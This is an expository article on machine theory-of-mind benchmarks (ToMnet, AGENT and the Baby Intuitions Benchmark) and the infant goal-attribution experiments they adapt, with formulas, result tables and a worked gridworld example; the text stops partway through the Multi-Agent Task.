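# Machine theory-of-mind benchmarks adapted from infant goal-inference tests: ToMnet, AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

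## The infant experiments behind the benchmarks

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing mental states to them, such as goals, desires and beliefs. Psychologists have found signs of goal attribution in infants under a year old by showing them someone performing an action, changing the scene, and measuring how long they look at what happens next.

Since 2018, artificial intelligence researchers have put computer models in the infant's place. ToMnet (2018) is a neural network that learns to predict the moves of unfamiliar agents in small grid worlds. AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), both from 2021, adapt specific infant experiments into thousands of generated videos. In all this work, the agent is the moving figure, and the observer is the infant, adult or model that watches it and forms expectations about it.

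### A hand and two toys

The psychologist Amanda Woodward published the best known of the infant experiments in 1998. An infant between five and nine months old faces a small stage with two toys on it, a ball on the left and a bear on the right. A hand reaches for the ball, grasps it and stays there until the trial ends. The experimenter repeats this until the infant habituates, which, as *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* explains, means that the infant's looking time has fallen to a level set in advance.

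The toys then change places. In one test event, the hand reaches to the right, along a new path, and grasps the ball. In the other, it reaches to the left, as before, and grasps the bear. Infants looked longer at the second event. This is slightly odd if infants simply notice new movements, because the reach to the left is the familiar one. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, take this to mean that the infants expected the hand to keep reaching for a preferred object, wherever it was.

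Infants' responses also depended on what did the reaching. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, summarize Woodward's finding as showing that infants attribute goals to animate actors but not to inanimate objects. This difference is harder to explain if any movement towards a toy draws the infant's eye to that toy. The actor need not be human, though. In later studies, infants also attributed a preference to a box in a puppet show, provided that the box appeared to move by itself.

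The psychologist Gergely Csibra argues in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003) that the toy swap doesn't show that infants understand the hand as reaching *in order to* get the toy. He accepts that they tie the grasping hand to the toy more readily than to the place, but they could do this just by associating the hand with the toy. Showing that they understand the reach as a means to a goal would require an action that makes sense only as a means to something.

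### A jump over an obstacle

Three years before Woodward's paper, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) set a stricter requirement in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. They argued that an infant who really attributes a goal to an agent should be able to work out the most rational way for the agent to reach that goal in a situation the infant has never seen.

Twelve-month-olds watched a computer animation in which a small circle moves towards a large circle, jumps over an obstacle between them and comes to rest beside the large circle. After habituation, the obstacle disappears. In one test event the small circle makes the same jump, and in the other it goes straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had just watched it many times and had never seen the straight path. Csibra reports the same pattern in nine-month-olds.

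A control condition makes the result much more convincing. Other infants saw the same jump during habituation, but with the obstacle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants then watched the same two test events and did not treat the needless jump as the surprising one. Both groups had seen the same movement and the same end point, and differed only in whether the jump they saw during habituation had been necessary.

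In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely argue that even a simple expectation that things take the shortest path involves a goal. A path can only be the shortest path to somewhere, so an infant with this expectation must pick out an end point and judge the movement against it. Csibra and Gergely add that infants also treat an action with fewer steps as more efficient, and do not always favour a short route if the agent would have to squeeze through a narrow gap.

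### Hidden obstacles and costly goals

Csibra and Gergely describe the infant's reasoning as relating an action, a goal, and the physical constraints of the scene. The three fit together when the action is an efficient way to reach the goal under those constraints. In the jumping experiment, the infant knows the goal and the new constraints and can work out the action. If infants reason this way, they should also be able to infer the goal from the action and constraints, or the constraints from the action and goal.

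In *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003) tested two of these. In one experiment, a large ball chased a small one and took a detour when the gap between two barriers was too narrow for it. Twelve-month-olds behaved as if they had inferred that the large ball was trying to catch the small one, even though both moved out of view before the chase ended. In the other experiment, a ball jumped towards another ball, but a screen hid the space it jumped over. When the screen was removed, infants looked longer if the space was empty than if it contained an obstacle. An empty space is physically possible, so it is surprising only to an observer who assumed that the ball had a reason to jump. Nine-month-olds failed both tasks, so this ability seems to develop later than the one the simpler jumping test measures.

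The remaining experiment concerns how much an agent wants something. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 ten-month-olds an animated agent that had to overcome an obstacle to reach each of two targets. The agent would jump a low barrier but not a medium one for the first target, and a medium barrier but not a high one for the second. Both targets then appeared on level ground, equally far from the agent, and it went to one of them. The researchers repeated the experiment with ramps of varying steepness and gaps of varying width.

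The agent had reached each target equally often, so a count of past choices gives no prediction. The costs do. Liu and colleagues assume that an agent picks actions to maximize a utility *U*, which is the reward *R* of the state *S* it reaches minus the cost *C* of the action *A* that takes it there:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

If staying put is worth zero, the agent should act only when the reward outweighs the effort. The first target must then be worth the effort of crossing a low barrier but not a medium one, while the second must be worth the effort of crossing a medium one. The agent therefore values the second target more, and an observer should expect the agent to choose it when both are equally easy to reach. The infants' looking times fit this prediction. Across the three experiments, they looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the agent chose the first target and 21.6 seconds when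 it chose the second.

Working backwards from actions to goals in this way is inverse planning. The observer asks which goals, rewards and costs would lead a roughly rational planner to act as the agent did. Liu and colleagues write the inference with Bayes' theorem:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | C, R) · P(R, C)

The left side is the probability of a set of rewards and costs, given the action the observer saw. On the right, the first term is how likely a rational planner with those rewards and costs would be to take that action, and the second is how plausible those rewards and costs were before the observer saw it. The researchers compared a computational model of this kind with simpler ones that tracked only costs, only rewards, or particular visible cues. Only the full model accounted for all their results and those of Woodward, of Gergely and colleagues, and of another study of efficient action.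 It is a stronger claim that infants carry out anything like the calculation itself. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants understand cost as felt effort or as physical force, and whether the ability comes from experience or guides infants from the start.

### Old movement or old goal

All of these studies measure surprise with the violation-of-expectation method. The infant first sees enough to form an expectation and then sees an outcome that either fits it or does not. If the infant looks longer at one outcome, that suggests the infant did not expect it, although psychologists dispute how much looking times can show.

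Changing the scene lets researchers test whether the infant encoded a movement or a goal. As long as the ball stays on the left, "the hand goes left" and "the hand goes for the ball" describe the same behaviour. Once the toys change places, the hand can repeat the old movement or reach for the ball, but not both, and the infant's surprise indicates which one the infant had encoded. Removing the obstacle separates "it jumps" from "it gets to the large circle" in the same way. According to Csibra and Gergely, this is how researchers test goal attribution in infants generally, by changing the environment while keeping the goal the same.

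The first two experiments also guard against a preference for visual novelty, because the unexpected outcome looks more like what the infant has already seen than the expected outcome does. An infant who cared only about novelty would therefore look longer at the expected outcome. The studies by Csibra and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues need other safeguards. In the hidden-obstacle experiment, the agent's movement is already over and the scene behind the screen varies. Liu and colleagues had to match how often and for how long the agent had pursued each target.

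The same ambiguity arises for a machine. In behaviour cloning, a neural network learns to predict an agent's next action from the current state of the scene, with no explicit variable for the agent's goal. Suppose that in every training video the agent starts from the same spot and moves to a ball on the left. The network may memorize that the agent goes left from that spot, or it may learn to represent the ball as the goal. Both lead to the same correct predictions unless somebody moves the ball, so a perfect score on more videos of this kind would not distinguish them.

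A network could pass such a test without inferring the agent's goal. If the training videos showed the ball in many places, the network could learn to predict movement towards round objects, and its predictions would still be correct after the swap. They would be wrong for an agent that preferred the bear, and the network might also predict that an agent would move straight into a wall. This is a good reason to test several kinds of change and to use agents with different preferences.

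Treger and Ullman show on a small scale how hard it can be for a network to learn when each description applies. They made sequences of simple pictures in which an actor moves to one of two objects and the objects then switch places. Animate actors, such as people, follow the object to its new location, while inanimate ones, such as suitcases, go back to the old location. A network trained on 320 sequences predicted the next move with about 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Four times as much data raised its accuracy to about 87%. An otherwise similar network reached 100% when its input marked each actor as animate or inanimate. The marker's meaning was not explained, but it matched the correct rule perfectly, so the second network didn't have to discover which actors belonged together.

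### ToMnet, AGENT and BIB

Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced ToMnet in 2018. The model is given some of an agent's past behaviour and predicts what that agent will do next. The agent moves one cell at a time in a gridworld, a flat board of square cells. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a board of 11 by 11 cells with randomly placed walls and four different objects. The agent gets a reward for reaching an object and a small penalty for each step and for hitting a wall. Rabinowitz and colleagues address the infant researchers' question without copying their experiments. Gandhi and colleagues object that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how abstract its predictions are.

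AGENT follows the infant experiments much more closely. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Harvard. Their team included all four researchers from the 2017 study of effort and preference. In AGENT's three-dimensional animations, an agent walks, jumps and climbs past walls, ramps, platforms and chasms to reach an object. The four scenarios correspond to the experiments above: Woodward's toys, the removed obstacle, the hidden obstacle, and the trade-off between effort and reward. Familiarization videos replace habituation. The model then sees a test video with an expected or unexpected outcome and rates how surprising it is. Shu and colleagues also collected ratings from adults, who on average found the unexpected outcomes more surprising.

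Gandhi and colleagues developed BIB at New York University in the same year. Its main scenes are gridworlds seen from above, in which plain geometric shapes serve as agents, objects and tools. Each episode has eight familiarization trials before the test. Like AGENT, BIB adapts Woodward's experiment and includes scenes in which an obstacle has been removed, but it has no hidden obstacles and no trade-off between effort and reward. It also draws on other infant studies. In one, infants who had learned which toy an actor preferred did not extend that preference to a different actor. In another, 12-month-olds understood that a person pulling a cloth wanted the toy lying on it. BIB also includes cases in which the preferred object is out of reach, and agents that move inefficiently from the start.

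Despite the name "theory of mind", the tests in ToMnet, AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark are far more about goals than beliefs. The classic test of belief is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it, which requires separating what Sally believes from what is true. The ToMnet paper includes a gridworld version, in which the agent's preferred object changes place while the agent is on its way to something else. AGENT leaves out false belief, and Shu and colleagues describe the abilities it covers as building blocks for understanding false belief later.

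An observer can attribute a goal without attributing any belief. Csibra notes that as long as an agent is right about its surroundings, "it wants to reach the ball and believes there is a wall" predicts the same movement as "the ball is its goal and there is a wall". The infant results he reviews are compatible with either reading. Gandhi and colleagues accordingly say that BIB addresses only one potential component of theory of mind, reasoning about what agents intend, and does not cover what agents perceive or believe.

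## ToMnet: learning to predict unfamiliar agents in gridworlds

Inverse planning assumes that agents pick actions that bring high rewards at low cost. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) asked how well an observer could predict agents' behavior without this assumption. Their neural network, ToMnet, learns by trying to predict the moves of a large population of agents and has no built-in notion of a reward, a cost or a plan.

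The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, had practical reasons for training a network instead of using inverse planning. In an inverse-planning model, somebody has to write the planner by hand, which gets harder as agents get more complicated. Such a model can also be slow, because it has to evaluate possible goals for each new agent. A network can make a prediction from observations in one pass, but only after a very long training period.

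### Learning to learn about agents

ToMnet trains on many agents, so it has to get better at predicting agents it has never encountered. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. A network trained on only one agent would learn that agent's habits, which are of little use for predicting others.

In each training example, the observer first gets a few past episodes in which a single agent moves around several maps. It then gets a current episode with the same agent on a new map, and has to predict what the agent will do there. The next example features another agent. The observer sees the whole map and every move, but it isn't given the agent's identity, rewards or decision rule.

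The past episodes serve as familiarization trials, and the current episode serves as a test trial. ToMnet assigns a probability to each thing the agent might do, rather than responding to an expected and an unexpected outcome. These probabilities are more informative than a looking time but harder to compare with one.

Rabinowitz and colleagues say ToMnet learns a general theory of mind and an agent-specific one. The general theory captures what the agents in the population have in common and is stored in the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. The agent-specific theory is what the network infers about one agent from its past episodes. In Bayesian terms, the first is a prior and the second a posterior. In several experiments the number of past episodes varies and is sometimes zero, so ToMnet also has to learn to predict an agent without seeing any of its past behavior.

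### Three networks in one

ToMnet consists of a character net, a mental state net and a prediction net, which train together.

The character net turns the agent's past behaviour into a character embedding, a short list of numbers that summarizes the agent. Let τᵢⱼ stand for the sequence of map states and moves of agent *i* in past episode *j*. The character net *f* processes each episode separately and adds up the results:

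e_char,i = Σⱼ f(τᵢⱼ)

The order of the episodes therefore makes no difference, and an agent with no past episodes gets a list of zeros. Adding also suits the problem because the log-likelihoods of independent observations add in Bayesian inference. *ToMCAT* (2025), which uses the same architecture to predict teammates, averages the episodes instead to handle a varying number of them. But averaging discards the number of episodes, even though five episodes of the same behaviour are stronger evidence than one.

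The mental state net *g* summarizes what the agent has done so far in the current episode *k*, up to the step before the prediction:

e_mental,i = g(τᵢₖ up to step t − 1, e_char,i)

ToMnet's mental state network matters when an agent's next move depends on what it has recently seen or done. Rabinowitz and colleagues leave this network out of their simpler experiments, where the observer makes its prediction at the start of the new map.

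The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the map, xₜ. Its first output is a probability for each of the agent's five possible actions (up, down, left, right and stay):

π̂(a | xₜ, e_char, e_mental)

It also gives the probability that the agent will consume each object, which means stepping onto it, before the episode ends. The last output is the expected state occupancy, a map of where the agent will spend its time. For a square *s*, the true value is

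SR(s) = (1/Z) Σ γ^Δt · I(agent is on s at step t + Δt)

where the sum runs over the remaining steps of the episode. The indicator *I* is one if the agent is on the square at that step and zero otherwise, and *Z* makes the values for all squares add up to one. The discount γ lies below one, so early visits count for more than late ones. ToMnet predicts this map for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which takes it from the next few steps to most of the route.

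Training penalizes the network for giving a low probability to what the agent actually does. For the next action, the penalty is −log π̂ of the agent's actual move. The other two outputs have similar penalties, and all three have equal weight.

### Agents that move at random

The first experiment is a toy problem with a known best answer. Each agent ignores the map and takes each of the five actions with a fixed probability. The researchers draw these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of numbers that add up to one. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how evenly the probability is spread across the actions. When α is 0.01, nearly all of it falls on one action, so one agent almost always goes left and another almost always goes up. When α is 3, the agents are much less predictable.

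Suppose an observer knows α and has seen *N* moves, of which *n* were action *a*. The exact Bayesian probability that the agent's next move is *a* is then

P(a) = (α + n) / (5α + N)

Before any observation, the probability that the agent steps left is 20%. Seeing it step left once raises this to 96% if α is 0.01, but only to 25% if α is 3. The right conclusion from one move therefore depends heavily on the population the agent comes from.

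Rabinowitz and colleagues trained separate ToMnets, each on 1,000 agents with the same α, and found that their predictions approximated the exact answer. A ToMnet trained on a mixture of predictable and unpredictable agents learned to expect both kinds. The researchers consider these results unsurprising given earlier work on meta-learning, but the results do show that the network can learn a sensible form of statistical inference when the answer is simple enough to check.

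In the same experiment, a ToMnet predicted new agents less well if they came from a population with a different α from its training population, because its predictions depend on the agents it trained on. An exact Bayesian observer with the wrong prior would also make worse predictions, so this problem isn't specific to neural networks.

### Agents with a preferred object

The goal experiments use the 11-by-11 board with four objects and up to four walls. An episode ends when the agent consumes an object or after 31 steps.

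Each agent has its own fixed reward for each object. The researchers draw the four rewards from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.01, so one object usually gets almost all of the total reward of 1. The agent loses 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. It plans by value iteration, which computes the best achievable total from every square, and then follows the best route. Because the penalty for crossing the board is small compared with the reward, these agents will go almost any distance for their preferred object.

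The map changes completely from one episode to the next. An agent might go up and to the right to reach an orange object on one map, but on another the orange object might be below it and behind a wall. An observer that had learned "goes up and right" or "goes to the top corner" would then predict badly, while one that had learned "goes to orange" would still predict well. Woodward's toy swap separates the old movement from the old goal once, at the end of the experiment, whereas in ToMnet the two are separated in every episode, and the walls and starting point change as well.

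This makes a simple memory of movements useless, but ToMnet also has some advantages over an infant. Its input contains a separate grid for each kind of object, so it doesn't have to identify objects from an image. More importantly, every training example includes a change of map, which gave ToMnet ample opportunity to learn that an agent follows an object to its new place. Woodward's infants saw the toys in one arrangement until the test, so nothing in the experiment had taught them that a hand follows a toy when it moves.

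In the first goal experiment, the observer saw one complete past episode and then the starting position on a new map. Its predictions of the next action, the object consumed and the route all resembled what the agents did. However, a complete episode ends with the agent standing on an object, which for these agents is nearly always the preferred one. The observer could do well by identifying that object and predicting a short route to the same kind of object on the new map. Csibra's objection to the toy-swap experiment applies here too, since an association between the agent and the object would be enough to produce these predictions.

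The second experiment is harder to pass in this way. The observer saw only a single moment from each of up to ten past maps, consisting of the layout, the agent's position and one move, so it usually didn't see the agent reach an object. A step to the left could be toward any of several objects, but a step on another map may rule some of them out. With more of these snapshots, ToMnet gave the agent's true next action a higher probability. To improve, it had to relate the direction of a step to the places the agent could be heading for, which is closer to inferring a goal from an action.

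Even with no snapshots, the network predicted better than chance. It predicted that agents would move away from corners, and that they would consume an object if it was the only one within reach. In one example, the agent starts in a closed-off chamber that contains only a blue object. ToMnet predicts that the agent will take it, even when given evidence that the agent prefers pink. This prediction is right because taking the blue object ends the episode, which stops the agent from losing more points.

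### Long detours and short trips

In a third version, 20% of the agents lose 0.5 reward per move instead of 0.01. Two extra steps cancel the reward for the preferred object, so these agents generally go to the closest object. The others still cross the board for the object they prefer. The observer isn't given the agent's type.

ToMnet learned to take the length of an agent's trip into account when inferring what the agent prefers. In one example, an agent takes a long path to an orange object, and ToMnet predicts that on a new map the agent will go to the orange object from any starting position. In another, the agent takes a short path to a green object. ToMnet then infers a preference for green with much less confidence, and mostly predicts that the agent will go to something nearby again.

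A rough calculation shows why this is reasonable. If each object is equally likely to be the preferred one, a low-cost agent goes to the nearest object about a quarter of the time, and a high-cost agent does so nearly always. Seeing an agent choose the nearest object therefore raises the probability that it is a high-cost agent from 20% to about 50%:

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

A long detour to one object when others are closer lowers this probability almost to zero.

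This is the most interesting of the goal results, because two agents can both end up on their preferred object and still justify different predictions, so the final object alone isn't enough to go on. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the inference to children's ability to reason about costs and rewards together, and cite the experiment by Liu and colleagues with jumping agents. ToMnet's problem is easier in one respect, because it has to tell apart two groups of agents whose costs differ by a factor of 50, and it has seen many examples of each. The infants in that experiment had to rank two targets by how much effort the same agent would make to reach them.

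The evidence from the goal experiments is also thinner than that from the random-agent experiments. It consists mostly of example maps on which the predictions look right, plus a curve showing that more snapshots improve the prediction of the next action. The researchers did not compare ToMnet with exact Bayesian inference or any inverse-planning model in these experiments. They could have done so, because they had chosen the distribution of rewards and the agents' planning method. The results therefore show that ToMnet picks up useful information about goals, but not how close it comes to using all of it.

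### Reading the preferred object from the embedding

Inverse planning explicitly estimates an agent's rewards, whereas ToMnet is trained only to predict behaviour. To see whether ToMnet had still learned something about rewards, Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers and plotted 100 agents as points on a plane.

The network's embeddings of the agents grouped by preferred object, with agents it had seen in no past episodes in the middle. The same pattern appeared when the network was trained to predict only the next action, not which object the agent would consume.

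This is good evidence that the embedding contains the agent's preference. That is unsurprising, because the agents in this experiment differ in very little else and the network has only two numbers with which to tell them apart. The plot doesn't show whether a point on the plane means "wants the orange object" or just makes the prediction net give higher probabilities to moves towards orange.

The embedding was also much harder to read once the agents became more varied. In a later experiment, two numbers were too few for the network to train well, and an embedding of eight numbers had no structure the researchers could recognize. After they added a penalty on how much information the embedding could carry, two of the eight numbers tracked the type of agent, two tracked its preferred object, and the other four carried no information. The embeddings also revealed that some agents without a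 memory explored by following the wall on their left and others by following the wall on their right, which the researchers hadn't known.

### Agents that cannot see the whole map

The agents in that later experiment were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error for rewards. To get the full reward, an agent had to reach a subgoal and then its preferred object. One type of agent was blind and knew only its own last action and reward. A second type saw the five-by-five area around it but had no memory, and a third had the same view and a memory.

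Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and then tested its predictions on 120 others. They also trained versions without one or both of the first two parts. The table gives each version's average penalty on the new agents, where lower is better.

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Object consumed | State occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither character net nor mental state net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
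| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, with character embeddings swapped between agents | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

The version with neither net is ordinary behaviour cloning and treats all agents alike. Adding both nets lowers the penalty for predicting the next action from 1.12 to 0.73, which corresponds to raising the typical probability given to the true move from 33% to 48%. Almost all of the improvement in predicting which object the agent consumes comes from the character net, which makes sense because an agent's past episodes show its preferences.

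The bottom row tests whether ToMnet relies on the character embedding. When the researchers gave it a different agent's embedding, its predictions were worse than with no embedding, because it made confident predictions for the wrong agent.

### Objects that move behind the agent's back

An agent with a limited view can be wrong about where things are. Rabinowitz and colleagues used this to build a version of the Sally-Anne task. Whenever an agent reaches the subgoal, the four other objects have a 10% chance of instantly swapping places. An agent with a five-by-five view notices the swap only if it affects squares within two steps of it. ToMnet sees the entire map, including swaps that the agent misses.

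For the test, the researchers chose agents that preferred a blue object and steered them along a fixed route. The agent passes the blue object, walks to the subgoal and would normally turn back for the blue object. Mao and colleagues match these steps to the original story: the agent is Sally, the blue object is her toy, and the swap stands in for Anne. By making the route longer or shorter, the researchers could place the swap outside or inside the agent's view. They then measured how much the swap reduced the probability that the agent would turn back:

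reduction = [P(back, no swap) − P(back, swap)] / P(back, no swap)

Agents that could see the swap became much less likely to turn back, while those that couldn't see it behaved as before and headed for the blue object's old location. ToMnet predicted both patterns. An observer that assumed the agent shared its view of the map would have got the second case wrong.

The researchers also tested swaps on ordinary, randomly generated maps. The pattern held, but ToMnet didn't learn a sharp boundary at the edge of the agent's view. It overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents' next moves, but correctly predicted that an agent who missed a swap would change course later, after discovering that the object was gone. When agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet adjusted its predictions to each agent using only that agent's past behaviour.

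A rule such as "nearby changes affect agents more than distant ones" would explain part of this, but it can't easily explain why ToMnet predicts that the agent will go back to the old location. The current map no longer shows the blue object there, so the network probably uses information from earlier in the episode. That gives it something that functions like a belief, at least about the location of an object on a small board.

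Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a copy of ToMnet on episodes with no swaps, and its predictions followed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the original had simply memorized how agents respond to swaps. They think an observer can learn the difference between the world and what an agent believes about it just by watching competent agents with limited sight, and they do not credit ToMnet's architecture for the result.

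ToMnet's predictions about behaviour don't directly show what an agent believes. The researchers therefore trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. For each object, a report assigns a probability to each of the 121 squares and to the object being absent. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would update their reports after a swap they could see, but not after one they couldn't. It also learned that agents with a narrower view were more likely to report false beliefs.

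These reports are a convenient but imperfect stand-in for beliefs. They come from the same internal state as the agent's moves but have no influence on those moves. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs access to other agents' beliefs during training, which an observer in the real world seldom has. It could not scale to predicting beliefs about everything, either. Another simplification, as *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, is that ToMnet has access to the entire grid during both training and testing. It therefore never has to work out what an agent might know that ToMnet does not.

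### New agents from a familiar population

ToMnet predicted agents it had never seen about as well as the agents it had trained on. In the experiment with blind and sighted agents, the penalty on its next-action predictions was 0.73 for new agents and 0.72 for familiar ones, so it had not just memorized individuals.

The new agents are much like the ones ToMnet was trained on. In the main goal experiments, nearly every agent prefers one of the same four objects and plans in the same way, so there are in effect four kinds of agent, and the network was trained on many examples of each. The new maps are generated in the same way as the old ones. The agents that learned by reinforcement come from new training runs, but they have the same four preferences and the same types of vision and memory.

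Gandhi and colleagues object that ToMnet's training and test episodes come from one distribution. Shu and colleagues likewise treat its evaluation as typical, and propose tests that require more generalization. If ToMnet has learned that agents take short routes to their preferred objects, it may have learned this as a general principle or as a large collection of patterns that covers boards of this size with walls of this type. Only a test outside the training distribution could distinguish the two, and AGENT and BIB later applied such tests to networks modelled on ToMnet.

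The criticism needs some qualification, because Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet outside its training distribution twice. It did worse on random agents from a different population, but it coped well with swaps even though it had trained without any. The second result is encouraging, though the agents and maps were otherwise familiar. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Aru and colleagues for the broader concern that deep learning systems may solve theory-of-mind tasks with shortcuts. The snapshot and detour experiments rule out the crudest shortcuts for ToMnet, such as repeating a movement or remembering the last object.

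ToMnet also trained on far more examples than an infant receives. Except in the random-agent experiment, each ToMnet trained on two million batches of 16, or 32 million examples. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, cited by Mao and colleagues, likens the resulting ability to infer goals to that of a six-month-old. He calculates that an infant learning the same way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for those six months. The comparison is a little unfair to ToMnet, because the researchers did not systematically tune the network and infants may start with some knowledge. Even so, the figure makes it unlikely that infants come to expect goal-directed behaviour through such training alone.

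## Trials that move or swap the goal object

BIB and AGENT stay closer to Woodward's experiment than ToMnet does. In both, the observer first watches an agent in one setting, then sees what the same agent does when the objects have changed places or when it must choose between them for the first time.

### The format of a BIB episode

A BIB episode has eight familiarization trials and one test trial, all set on a 10-by-10 grid seen from above. The agent has no eyes or limbs and can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Gandhi and colleagues assume that it can see over the walls and therefore always knows where both objects are. The task therefore doesn't require reasoning about the agent's beliefs, since an agent that goes to the wrong object cannot have overlooked the right one.

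Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,000 episodes for each of five evaluation tasks. Each episode has an expected and an unexpected outcome, for a total of 2,000 videos per task. The two outcomes usually follow the same eight familiarization trials, so any difference in the observer's surprise must come from the test trial. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, note that in some pairs the same test trial follows two different sets of familiarization trials. BIB uses these pairs for agents that move inefficiently.

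Models also get 28,000 background episodes to train on, as a generous substitute for what an infant learns during familiarization. In 10,000 episodes, an agent crosses the grid to a single object. In another 10,000, two objects lie right next to the agent, in varying positions, and the agent keeps choosing the same one. No background episode shows an agent crossing the grid to reach the object it prefers over another, so a model has to combine what it learned from the two kinds of episode. The background episodes contain only expected outcomes, so a model cannot learn from labelled examples to sort videos into expected and unexpected.

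### The Preference Task

The Preference Task is BIB's version of Woodward's toy swap. During familiarization, the agent always starts from the same square and goes to the same one of two objects. Each object stays in roughly its own part of the grid. The grid itself doesn't change during this task (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023, *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*). At this point, the agent might be pursuing the object, heading for the place or just repeating a sequence of steps.

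For the test, Gandhi and colleagues reuse the two squares that held the objects in one of the familiarization trials, but swap the objects. Nothing else about the scene is new. The expected and unexpected outcomes both start from this scene, so an observer can't tell them apart until the agent moves.

In the expected outcome, the agent takes a new path to a new location to reach its preferred object. In the unexpected outcome, it takes the old path to the old location and reaches the other object. As in Woodward's experiment, an observer that reacts only to novelty in the agent's movement will get the answer wrong.

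The swap also makes low scores informative. BIB measures pairwise accuracy, the share of matched pairs in which the observer is more surprised by the unexpected outcome. An observer that guesses will score about 50%. One that expects the agent to return to the same place will be wrong nearly every time, because every test in this task swaps the objects. A score far below 50% therefore suggests that the observer learned from familiarization where the agent goes instead of which object it goes to.

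A high score is harder to interpret, because BIB has no agents that prefer a place. An observer could score well by assuming from the start that all agents pursue objects, without learning this from their behaviour. Treger and Ullman avoid this problem in their picture sequences, where half of the actors are inanimate and return to the old place. In their longer sequences, an actor first shows how it responds to a swap and then encounters two new objects. An observer can therefore use the earlier part of the sequence to infer the actor's rule, even if the actor is new to it.

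### A worked example

Suppose the agent starts in column 5, row 1, written (5, 1), counting from the bottom left. It prefers a blue object to a red one, and no walls are in the way. In one familiarization trial, blue is at (2, 5) and red is at (8, 6). The agent moves diagonally through (4, 2) and (3, 3) to (2, 4), then straight up to blue. In the other seven trials, each object is within a square or so of these positions, and the agent makes much the same trip.

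At test, red is at (2, 5) and blue is at (8, 6). In the expected outcome, the agent moves diagonally through (6, 2) and (7, 3) to (8, 4), then up two squares to blue. In the unexpected outcome, it repeats the earlier path exactly and ends at red.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count a straight step as 1 and a diagonal step as √2. By this measure, the preferred object is now slightly farther away than the other one:

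distance to red = 3√2 + 1 ≈ 5.24

distance to blue = 3√2 + 2 ≈ 6.24

The table shows what four simple observers would predict for this test and for three variations on it, where the right answer is always blue. The first observer expects the agent to go to the same object as before, the second expects it to go to the same place, and the third expects it to repeat the same steps. The fourth ignores familiarization and expects the agent to go to whichever object is nearer.

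| Test scene | Tracks the object | Tracks the place | Repeats the path | Picks the nearer object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects exchanged: blue (8, 6), red (2, 5) | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| Objects exchanged, blue nearer: blue (8, 5), red (2, 6) | Blue | Red | Red | Blue |
| Objects not exchanged: blue (2, 5), red (8, 6) | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Objects exchanged and agent starts at (8, 1): blue (8, 6), red (2, 5) | Blue | Red | Empty square (5, 5) | Blue |

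Only the observer that tracks the object gets the original test right. If blue is nearer after the exchange, the observer that ignores familiarization is also right. Gandhi and colleagues positioned the objects so that the preferred one was not consistently closer or farther away, which should keep this observer's score close to 50% over many episodes.

The bottom two rows show scenes that the Preference Task doesn't include. If the objects stay where they were, all four observers are right, so the test can't distinguish them. If the agent starts somewhere new, the observer that tracks the place and the one that repeats the path make different predictions. The Preference Task keeps the starting square fixed, so it cannot show which of these two mistakes an observer is making. This limitation is fairly minor, because either mistake means that the observer has missed the preferred object.

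Unequal distances cause a different problem when the observer is an infant, because a longer trip gives the infant more movement to watch, which could lengthen looking time whether or not the outcome is surprising. For their infant experiment, Stojnić and colleagues therefore chose a test trial in which both objects were exactly the same distance from the agent.

### The Multi-Agent Task

The Multi-Agent Task tests whether an observer attributes a preference to the agent that showed it. If one agent keeps going to the blue object, that is good evidence of what it will do next, but much weaker evidence of what a different agent will do.

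As before, one agent consistently chooses the same object during familiarization, but the objects now appear in widely varying parts of the grid, so remembering a place doesn't help. At test, the objects are in new positions, and either the familiar agent or a new one goes to one of them. Of the four possible outcomes, Gandhi and colleagues label one expected and one unexpected, and say that the observer should have weak or no expectations about the two with the new agent.

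A small calculation shows how this could work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give each agent its own set of probabilities for choosing each object, and start every agent from the same prior. If the prior treats all degrees of preference between two objects as equally likely, then the probability that an agent will choose an object it has chosen *n* times out of *N* is

P = (1 + n) / (2 + N)

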